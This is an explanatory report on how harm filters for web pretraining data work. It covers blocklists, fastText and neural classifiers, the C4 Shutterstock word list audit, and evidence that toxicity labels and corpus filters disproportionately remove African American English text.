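# How harm filters for web text confuse depicting, endorsing and instructing

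## How harm filters work, and the difference between depicting, endorsing and instructing

Most of a large language model's knowledge comes from its pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words, mainly from the web. The web also holds pornography, racist abuse, fraud manuals and other material that developers would rather not train their models on. They therefore run harm filters, programs that delete text that counts as harmful by some measure before training begins. Nobody can read billions of pages, so the filters have to use little computation per page, and filters like that rely mostly on vocabulary.

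A page's vocabulary is a poor guide to its purpose. A novel about a violent marriage, a court report and a victim's account use many of the same words as a page that endorses the violence, while a con man's letter may contain no offensive words. Filters therefore tend to delete fiction, quoted abuse and other acceptable writing, and let polite manipulation through. How serious these errors are depends on the text a filter receives and what its makers built it to detect.

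### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot is a partial sample of the pages a crawler can reach from a list of starting addresses that dates back to 2008, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Commercial developers use Common Crawl too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists it among that model's sources, and OpenAI's document on an earlier model, *GPT-5.6*, mentions safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive material in the data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that companies seldom publish their filters. Most of what outsiders know about filters therefore comes from open projects.

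*Olmo 3* (2025) gives document counts for each filtering step. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its training data along with its models. The researchers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls and extracted the plain text from the HTML. They used a list of blocked web addresses to remove spam and adult sites, then applied simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion. Small classifiers sorted those pages into 24 topics (one of them "Adult Content") and scored their quality. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty of the original documents. Most of the removed pages were dropped for reasons unrelated to harm.

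Harm filtering can happen at several points along this path. An address blocklist acts before any program analyzes the text. Other filters delete whole documents or single sentences. Deleting single sentences preserves the rest of the page, but the filter evaluates each sentence without the surrounding text.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest harm filter is a blocklist, which deletes any document or sentence that contains a listed word. The program only compares strings of letters. Some developers use a less strict rule. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model for phones, instead limits the proportion of profane words, so that one swear word does not get a whole document deleted.

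Blocklists can also act as a first sieve. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in removing knowledge useful for biological weapons, a page went on to a neural classifier only if it contained enough listed terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of pretraining documents had too few and passed without further checks. This saves computing power, because string lookups need a trivial amount compared with a machine-learning model, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the project.

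The next type of filter is a small statistical classifier, usually built with a program called fastText. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector, a row of numbers that the program learns from labelled examples. To classify a text, the program averages the vectors of its words and multiplies the average by a set of weights for each label. In the paper's notation, the result is *f*(*BAx*), where *x* records which words occur, *A* is the table of word vectors, *B* holds the weights, and *f* turns the product into probabilities.

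Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "Anna cheated Tom" and "Tom cheated Anna" come out the same. Joulin and colleagues recover a little of the order by adding vectors for short runs of words. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) builds each word's vector from fragments a few letters long, so "cheated" and "cheating" share parts and an unfamiliar spelling still gets a vector. These methods process half a million sentences in under a minute on an ordinary processor.

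*Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier Allen Institute corpus, trained two fastText classifiers, one for "hate" and one for sexual material, on the Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. It ran both on Common Crawl one sentence at a time and deleted every sentence that scored too high. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reused both classifiers to prepare a corpus whose sources include court opinions and books from before 1929, which are very different from online comments.

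Neural toxicity classifiers are larger and process words in order and in relation to one another, so they can treat "kill" in "kill the lights" differently from "kill" in a threat. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a typical one, a general-purpose language model (DeBERTaV3) trained further on 320,000 Jigsaw examples. It outputs the probability that a text is toxic, which here covers obscenity, threats, insults and identity-based hate, but not fraud.

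These models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested HateBERT, a model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities, on the first 512 or so tokens (words or parts of words) of each page, and found that a window of 1,024 tokens worked slightly better for the team's own model. To score long pages with Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, the team split each page into pieces of 500 characters, or about eighty words, and gave the whole page the score of its most toxic piece.

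The newest option is a large language model that receives a written policy together with the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer writes the rule and can change it without retraining the model. Guard models are closely related. They are language models trained to sort text under a list of harms, and the lists differ a good deal. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares guard models including Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 14 categories, and MD-Judge, which has 66.

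Such a model isn't used on everything, mostly because it is slow and needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI says these demands make gpt-oss-safeguard hard to run on all of a platform's content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. The usual workaround is to train a small model on labels from a large one. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4 Omni label three million web pages under a written prompt, then trained a much smaller model on a sample of those labels. So even where a careful policy exists, most of the corpus may be filtered by a model that has only learned to imitate it.

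### One act, six texts

In this report, depiction means showing or reporting harmful conduct, in fiction, news, history or testimony, without recommending it. Endorsement means presenting the conduct as good, justified or worth imitating. Instruction means giving a reader usable guidance for doing it, whatever the tone. The six invented texts below are all about the same act, cheating an elderly relative out of her savings.

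A scene in a novel:

> Danny slid the form under her saucer. "It's just for the gas, Gran." She signed where his finger was and asked if he was eating properly. By Friday the account was empty and he had a new jacket.

A news report:

> A judge on Tuesday jailed a 34-year-old man who took £41,000 from his grandmother's savings. He had told her that the papers were for a gas bill.

A quotation with condemnation:

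> My cousin said it in front of everyone, the stupid bitch will never miss it. She raised him. I hope he's ashamed for the rest of his life.

An approving post:

> Good for him honestly. Forty grand sitting there doing nothing and she's 83. More grandkids should have the nerve.

An example of instructing would be a how-to page with numbered steps, in the flat tone of a software manual, for getting control of an older relative's account without the bank or the family noticing.

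And a letter:

> Dear Aunt Rose, I do hope the hip is mending. The bank is asking families to move their savings somewhere safer this month, and I'd hate you to have the worry. If you sign the enclosed I'll see to the rest. There's no need to trouble Helen with it.

The novel, the news report and the angry cousin's post depict the fraud. The approving post endorses it, and the how-to page instructs readers in how to commit it. The letter is the fraud itself, or at least an attempt at it, so it does none of these. It belongs with polite manipulation, which is text that deceives, pressures or demeans in courteous words.

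The categories can overlap. A news report with enough procedural detail would instruct as well as depict, and a page that opens with "never do this" but then lists workable steps is still instruction. The hardest cases depend on who the page is for. A bank's guide to spotting a fraud and a swindler's guide to committing it could share most of their sentences. Mendu and colleagues sort pages by intent. Their "topical" category is for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as cybersecurity awareness material. Their "toxic" category covers both promotion and instruction, including detailed guides to financial fraud.

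Some developers care almost exclusively about instruction. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The resulting model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and its useful abilities held up. Such a filter doesn't need to detect rudeness, but a textbook and a weapons manual can be hard for it to tell apart because they can contain the same facts.

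Another distinction, between use and mention, applies to words rather than pages. "My grandmother's savings are gone" uses the word "savings", while "'Savings' has seven letters" mentions it. Reporting someone else's words is also mention. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trace the idea in philosophy to Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine in the 1930s and 1940s. They apply it to counterspeech, in which people answer hateful or false statements, often by repeating them. They note that informal writing online often lacks the quotation marks or italics that would signal a mention. The condemning post above also lacks them, so only the phrase "my cousin said it" shows that the writer is mentioning the words "stupid bitch", which the cousin used.

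The distinction between using and mentioning words doesn't help classify the other texts, though. The novelist uses nearly every word in that scene without recommending anything, and the approving post quotes no one and contains no insult.

### What a reader has and a filter lacks

A human reader tells the six texts apart by who is speaking, what stance they take, what genre the text belongs to, whom it addresses, and what surrounds it. Each kind of filter receives a different part of this evidence.

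| Filter | Text it receives | Speaker and stance | Genre and audience | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Matching words, or their share of the total | None | None | None |
| fastText, run by sentence | The words and short word sequences of one sentence | Traces, such as "said" or "ashamed" | Traces in the vocabulary | None outside the sentence |
| Neural toxicity classifier | A passage in order, often up to 512 tokens | Whatever the passage makes clear | Hints in style and layout | Only what fits in the window |
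| Large language model with a policy | The text and the written rule | Whatever the text makes clear | Often inferable from the text | As much as the developer supplies |

A blocklist containing "bitch" removes only one of the six texts, the condemning post. A sentence-level classifier might delete only that post's first sentence, leaving "She raised him. I hope he's ashamed for the rest of his life," with no sign of what he did. A classifier trained on insults and threats would not have learned to flag anything in the approving post, the how-to page or the letter. A neural classifier with the whole condemning post in its window is more likely to classify it correctly, but a larger window helps little with the letter if nobody trained the classifier to detect fraud.

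Cleaning can remove useful context before any harm filter runs. Plain text usually loses the italics and indented blocks that set off a quotation. In Dolma, an earlier step had already removed about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation menus, which show a visitor whether the site is a newspaper, a fiction archive or a forum. The classifiers judged each sentence separately, so they could not have used the headers and menus anyway.

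A large language model with a sensible policy on fraud could probably sort five of the six texts correctly. It might well flag the letter as suspicious too, because the letter urges haste and asks the reader not to tell Helen. But whether the letter is a fraud depends on whether the bank is really asking families to move their savings, which the text doesn't show. The same letter becomes a depiction if a charity posts it on its website under the line "One of our callers received this", but the filter needs to receive that line too to classify it correctly.

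### Thresholds, precision and recall

Classifiers that output a score need a threshold, the score above which developers treat a text as harmful. Dolma's developers tried a threshold of 0.4, which removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, and one of 0.0004, which removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the lower threshold in effect removed anything even slightly suspect. Small test models generally did better on standard benchmarks after the stricter filtering, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach their target size. Neither benchmark scores nor corpus size is a good guide to which texts are harmful.

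At any threshold, a filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an acceptable text that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

To apply these numbers to web text, suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pages. Of these, 20,000 are harmful, 80,000 are topical (such as news reports and health guides on harmful subjects), and 900,000 have nothing to do with harm. The filter deletes every page it flags.

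| Hypothetical pages | Number | Share flagged | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 |
| Topical | 80,000 | 10% | 8,000 |
| Unrelated | 900,000 | 0.2% | 1,800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.58% | 25,800 |

Recall is 80%, since the filter misses 4,000 of the 20,000 harmful pages. Precision is 62%, since 16,000 of the 25,800 pages it removes are harmful. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.70. The filter wrongly removes 9,800 pages, which is only 1% of all the acceptable ones. Of these, 8,000 are topical, so topical pages make up about 82% of the wrongful removals but only 8% of the corpus.

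Precision also depends heavily on the mix of pages in the test. When tested on 1,000 harmful pages and 1,000 unrelated ones, the same filter flags 800 of the harmful pages and 2 of the unrelated ones, for a precision above 99%. If topical pages replace the unrelated ones, precision drops to 89%, and on the full corpus it is 62%. A high precision figure therefore means little unless one knows how many topical pages the test included.

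The proportions in the example are realistic. Mendu and colleagues estimated that toxic pages make up 4.1% of raw Common Crawl, and 2.1% and 3.9% of C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned corpora derived from it. For topical pages, the figures were 3.4%, 6.8% and 10.6%. The estimates rely on GPT-4 Omni's labels, which may contain errors, but the higher share of topical pages in the cleaned corpora makes sense. Quality filters discard shopping pages and keep news, health and law, where people write about harmful things for good reasons. At the hypothetical filter's error rates, topical pages would account for about 65% of the wrongful removals in raw Common Crawl and 86% in FineWeb.

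## The C4 word blocklist

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), one of the two cleaned corpora in the estimates above, is a rare case where outsiders can compare a corpus with and without its harm filter. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built it at Google to train a language model called T5, and they describe the process in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

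C4 is the text of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, cleaned with a few simple rules. The rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped any page containing a curly bracket, which usually means computer code, or the dummy text "lorem ipsum". Another rule dropped every page containing any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". About 750 gigabytes of English text remained.

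Raffel and colleagues describe the word rule in one line. They adopted it because they thought offensive language, like placeholder text and source code, was unlikely to help with the model's intended tasks.

### A list made for a search box

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock image company. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company's engineers used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. They chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and they invited the public to add words.

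*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counts 403 entries in the English version of the list. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes most of the entries as sexual, with a handful of racial slurs and some words linked to white supremacy, such as "swastika".

An overly broad list does little damage when it only filters search suggestions. The list includes "sex", but someone who needs a picture for an article on sex education can still type the word if the search box doesn't suggest it, whereas C4's filter deletes the whole article for containing it.

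Orr's July 2022 interview with one of C4's creators, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, explains more clearly than Google's own paper why its engineers borrowed the list. According to the creator, none of the nine engineers working on T5 was in charge of the dataset, and the team didn't want to decide for itself what counted as good web content. Google also wouldn't have let them release an exclusion list of their own. Using a public list avoided both problems, and the creator called it "the best bad option". The creator also described the filtering as "bone-headed" and the loss of text by and about marginalized people as "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one engineer's memory three years later, but Shutterstock's own account confirms that the list wasn't designed for choosing training data.

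### What the list removed

Google released the code for C4 but not the corpus, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. In 2021 Dodge, Sap and colleagues published a copy of C4 with their paper *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, along with a second version made without the blocklist. The two versions differ only by the documents the blocklist removed, about 30 million.

To find out what these documents were about, the researchers sampled 100,000 at random and turned each into a row of numbers that gives most weight to words that are frequent in that document and rare elsewhere. K-means, a standard algorithm, then sorted the documents into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

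The list is made up mainly of sexual words, but if the sample is representative, it removed about 9 million pages from largely sexual clusters and 21 million from the rest. The 31% from sexual clusters doesn't measure the filter's precision, because those clusters can include pages of health advice. Some of the other 69% also probably deserved removal by the list's own standard, since racist pages would mostly fall outside the sexual clusters.

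Dodge and colleagues then looked at pages that mention particular groups of people. They searched for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated how strongly each one went with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

log [ P(mention and removal) / ( P(mention) × P(removal) ) ].

A term's score is zero if pages containing it are removed as often as other pages, and positive if they are removed more often. Terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual") scored highest, above the racial and ethnic terms.

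Pornography alone could produce that result, since porn sites use words like "lesbian" as labels. So the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents. Of those, 22% of the ones mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of the ones mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages fit a sample of 50 for each word, in which case 11 and 18 documents would have been neither offensive nor sexual. With samples that small, the true shares could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

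Most of the removed pages with these words were the kind the list was meant to catch, but a substantial minority were not. Measuring how much acceptable writing about gay people C4 lost to the filter overall would require reading the pages that stayed in as well.

### Removal rates by dialect

The audit's best-known figures are about dialect. Dodge and colleagues couldn't know who had written each page, so they used a model that an earlier team had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how closely a text resembles each of four varieties of English, and the researchers labeled each page with the most probable one.

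| Most likely variety | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The differences are very large, but they are reliable only if a model of tweets also works on web pages, which are longer and usually more formal. The measurement is also partly circular. The blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. That word gets a page deleted, and it probably also makes the page look more like the tweets behind the African American English label. The filter removed these pages either way, but the 42% could include both pages of quoted song lyrics and pages written in the dialect. Later studies checked the measurement on other text, including *Data Caricatures* (2025), which is covered in the next section.

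The four rates don't quite fit the corpus totals either. Nearly all of C4 is in the white-aligned and "other" categories, so the list should have removed a little over 6% of all pages, but it removed 7.6%. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, though it is too small to account for the gap between 6% and 42%.

The blocklist also isn't the main reason that C4 has so little African American English. The model gave that label to only 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus, or roughly 256,000. If the blocklist removed 42% of such pages, there were about 440,000 before, which is still only 0.11%. Other possible causes include which pages Common Crawl collects, the other cleaning rules, and the model failing to recognize the dialect in some web pages.

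### Why long documents seldom survive

The document counts in the audit hide another effect, which shows up once tokens are counted too.

| | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| C4 as released | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the blocklist | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. On average, a removed document was more than three times as long as one that stayed.

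A filter that removes a document for a single listed word would tend to remove long documents more often than short ones, even if listed words were equally frequent in both, because every extra word is another chance of a match. Suppose one token in 20,000 is a listed word and these words occur independently. The filter then removes a document of *n* tokens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ.

| Hypothetical document | Tokens | Expected listed words | Chance of removal |
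|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 400 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Magazine feature | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Long court judgment | 20,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Novel | 100,000 | 5 | 99% |

All four have the same density of listed words, and by that measure the novel is no more offensive than the web page.

Listed words cluster in real text, so a text with one is likely to have several, while a long engineering manual may have none. The filter therefore keeps some long documents that the formula predicts it would remove. The calculation also doesn't prove that length caused the pattern in C4. Pornographic pages may be longer than average, and Dodge and colleagues don't break the removals down by length and topic together, which would be necessary to separate the two effects.

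A "document" in C4 is the text from one web address, so the blocklist had few complete novels to filter. A chapter posted on its own might have the same 22% risk as the magazine feature. The rule would do far more damage to a collection of whole books.

The effect of length can make the blocklist more likely to remove depictions of harm than endorsements of it. Novels, trial records, histories and personal testimony depict cruelty at length, but a text can endorse it in a sentence or two. The approving post about the stolen savings has about 20 words, so at the same hypothetical rate it would have a 0.1% chance of removal.

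### The case for a blocklist, and the audit's recommendation

The C4 engineers had a real problem to solve. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl. Few responses take less effort than a word list, which needs no training data. The list also removes pornography. Most developers would be happy to lose the roughly 9 million pages in sexual clusters, and even Bender and colleagues, who object to the list, grant that it may work against pornography and some kinds of hate speech.

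People can also inspect a blocklist by reading it, which they can't do with the weights of a neural classifier. Anyone can read the 403 entries in a few minutes and notice a questionable one. Bender and colleagues singled out "twink", a slang word for a slim young gay man, and argued that deleting pages that contain it would suppress online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. Dodge and colleagues could measure the list's effects so precisely because they could leave out one known rule and keep all the others.

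They nevertheless recommend against using blocklists to build corpora from web text. They argue that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it and in what setting, and that hateful and lewd writing can avoid the listed words, for example through innuendo. They also expect models trained on the filtered text to work poorly on writing by and about minorities, which would make tools such as translation and search less useful to those people. That last point is plausible, but the audit didn't test it, which would have required training one model on each version of the corpus and comparing them.

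The audit also describes what the list removed without estimating recall. Plenty seems to have got through. Orr cites a Washington Post investigation that found pornography in C4, as well as more than 72,000 uses of "swastika", a word on the list. If the filter had removed every page containing a listed word, none should have remained. Orr doesn't explain why they did. Someone may have added the word to the list after Google's engineers copied it, since Shutterstock accepts contributions.

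The recommendation is convincing for C4's rule, which deletes a page of any length over a single match, but it is less clearly right for word lists in general. Many of the wrongful removals result from how the program responds to a match, and a developer can change that response without giving up the list.

### Blocklists in recent corpora

Some corpora still use the Shutterstock list. The clearest recent case is the small German model in *From Data to Device* (July 2026). The paper uses the German and English versions of the list and limits the share of profane words to 0.005, or one word in 200. The hypothetical novel, with five listed words in 100,000, would pass easily at a hundredth of that limit.

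This removes most of the bias against long documents but doesn't help a short text that quotes an insult. Any text under 200 words still fails on a single match, whether the writer is using the word or only mentioning it. The condemning post about the stolen savings has 28 words, so if the list includes the insult, the share is about 0.036, seven times the limit.

The stricter rule was still in use for Dutch at the end of 2024. *Fietje* (2024) presents a Dutch language model whose training data excluded every document containing even one word from a list drawn partly from Wikipedia's page on Dutch profanity. The developer acknowledged that some entries are ambiguous. "Zak" can be an insult but is also the ordinary word for a bag, and "uilskuiken" means both a nitwit and a young owl. The list also includes "pleuritis", the medical name for an inflammation around the lungs, so the filter would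 also have removed a Dutch page explaining the illness. The developer accepted such losses because the project was giving an existing model further training rather than training one from scratch. Later versions were meant to refine the list and add other measures, such as automatic classifiers.

Other developers now write blocklists for subjects other than profanity, like the biology terms in *Deep Ignorance*. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it, uses a handmade list with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The researchers labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people. They wanted a list that would catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The resulting list also catches articles and technical documents on software,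 ecology and military affairs. That may be reasonable for an experiment that needs as little of this material as possible in the training data. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of error in C4, but here the researchers decided in advance how much data they were willing to remove.

A word list can also be used to find text without removing it. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search index for the training data of Apertus, a Swiss language model. Its developers searched the index for terms from the Shutterstock list, a larger dictionary of slurs and a short list of chemical weapons agents to locate potentially harmful text. A false match here wastes a little of someone's time but doesn't remove the page from the corpus.

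The Shutterstock list is no longer maintained, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, an unofficial successor. The new list has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, merged from lists found around the web, and the project is still asking native speakers to review it. If one listed word were enough to remove a page, a list that much longer would remove many more acceptable pages.

It is unknown how many commercial models depend on such lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed reports up to about the end of 2024 and classed three model families, T5, Falcon and Gemma, as using word lists or other fixed rules for filtering. Google's report on Gemma mentions only "heuristics", which may or may not include a word list. The surveyed reports for ten others, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any filtering for harm.

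## African American English in toxicity labels and corpus filters

A blocklist can penalize a dialect only through the words on the list. A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can also respond to spelling, grammar and everyday vocabulary that nobody would put on a blocklist. Most of the evidence concerns African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Its speakers can leave out "is" ("He at home") and use "be" for things that happen regularly ("He be driving").

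The problem starts with the people who label the classifier's training examples. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can just mean "I saw him yesterday". Annotators usually see the sentence alone, without knowing who wrote it or to whom, and those who don't know the idiom may well mark it offensive. From thousands of such labels, the classifier learns to associate words and spellings common in the dialect with offensiveness, and it scores new text containing them higher. A filter with one threshold for all text will then delete a larger share of harmless writing in the dialect than of other harmless writing. Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, as Sap, Card and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019).

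The same thing can happen even when every label is correct. Abuse is rare in random posts, so people who build these datasets often search for slurs to find enough of it. If most of the dialect posts they collect this way are abusive, the classifier will learn to link the dialect with abuse.

### Labels and errors in two sets of tweets

Sap and colleagues first reported this finding. Earlier work on bias in hate-speech data had looked only at explicit mentions of groups, such as "woman" or "queer". Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of tweets. The first contained 24,783 tweets, found by searching Twitter for terms from an online database of hate speech. Crowd workers had labelled about 83% of them hate speech or offensive, and the rest neither. The second contained 99,996 tweets, of which workers had labelled about 32% hateful or abusive and the rest spam or "none".

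The team estimated dialect with the same tweet-based model that Dodge and colleagues later ran on C4. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first set and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The team then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. Each percentage below is a share of the tweets that annotators had not put in the given category.

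| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First set: wrongly classified as "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First set: wrongly classified as "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second set: wrongly classified as "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second set: wrongly classified as "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

So the classifiers wrongly flagged far more tweets in African American English and missed more of the bad ones in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this. On the first set, it was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier usually did the same.

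These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct. When an annotator wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the tweet counted as correctly classified, so the real gap may be larger. But some of the 46.3% may be tweets labelled as hate speech that the classifier put in the milder category.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two sets. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In another collection, whose users had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. This second comparison doesn't depend on a program guessing the dialect. The gap is smaller, as one would expect, since many African Americans don't use the dialect in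 every tweet or at all. For both comparisons, the researchers state that they assume the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, but they didn't test this.

To check whether a single word explained the correlations, the team recalculated them repeatedly, each time leaving out every tweet that contained a particular word. Nearly all the correlations held up. The exception was the label "hateful" in the second set, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The correlation for "abusive" rose slightly without those tweets.

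Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern in 2019. They trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often in African American English, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

### Telling annotators the likely dialect

If annotators mislabel tweets in African American English because they don't recognize the dialect, telling them about it should change their answers. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw the model's estimate of its dialect, and a third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

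| Question | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of the differences from the "tweet only" group are statistically significant except the small drop from 26.9% to 23.2%.

The drop of 9 to 12 points can't be attributed to dialect information alone, because the instructions for the second and third groups also said that certain words, including the reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless when African Americans use them. Workers who followed that advice would have changed some of their answers. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, and that three-quarters of them were white. Still, the drop does show that the labels depend partly on what a dataset's makers tell annotators,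 which a developer can easily change.

Toxicity labels also depend on who the annotators are. The 2026 review describes a later study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Instructions to annotators may do little to reduce these differences.

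### The dialect's share of twelve corpora

Tweets are very different from the web pages used to train language models. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines the same question in pretraining corpora. Deas, Vente and their co-authors ran the tweet-based dialect model on 12 open corpora, sampling four of them because of their size, and counted the documents for which African American English was the most likely label.

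| Corpus | Share labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is only lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu has one of the strictest filters. About one document in 110,000 in FineWeb-Edu is in African American English, roughly a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. The share is lower because FineWeb-Edu's developers kept pages that a classifier rated as educational, not because of harm filtering. That classifier would exclude a post about someone's weekend in any dialect.

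The dialect model labelled 447,032 documents as African American English in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. This is close to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported, but it can't independently confirm their figure because both teams used the same model.

### Sixteen filters on web pages, speech, tweets and lyrics

The researchers then tested 16 automatic filters. Only one is a harm filter, the fastText toxicity classifier from *Dolma*. Another detects whether a text is in English, and the rest estimate quality, for example by measuring how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or asking a language model to rate it. For the first test, they took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect model scored at 0.8 or higher for African American English, and an equal number that it scored at 0.8 or higher for white-aligned English, which the paper calls White Mainstream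 English.

Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the toxicity and language filters, gave the African American English texts lower average scores and so were more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their model of good text, which is surprising because very little of Wikipedia is in the dialect.

The test compares average scores, so it doesn't measure how many texts each filter would delete at the threshold its developers use. The texts labelled African American English were also about a third shorter on average than the others, and a quality filter might give them lower scores for that reason.

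A second test used sources more certain to contain the dialect: transcripts of conversations with African American speakers, tweets, and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than either of the other two, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The transcripts have the dialect's grammar but little of the slang and respelling found in tweets and songs, so vocabulary and spelling probably lower the scores more than grammar does. But the test had no matching transcripts of white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two groups' ordinary speech equally. Few such transcripts exist online, so even a filter that is more likely to keep them will add little natural speech to a web corpus.

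### How well the dialect model works on web pages

All the corpus figures and the first filter test depend on the accuracy of the dialect model, which works mainly by recognizing words. *Data Caricatures* checked the model by asking three native speakers of the dialect, all with some training in linguistics, to read 1,054 C4 texts that the model had labelled African American English. The speakers agreed well with each other about whether a text contained recognizable features of the dialect (Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they often disagreed with the model.

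| Probability from the dialect model | Documents in C4 | Share in which judges found the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

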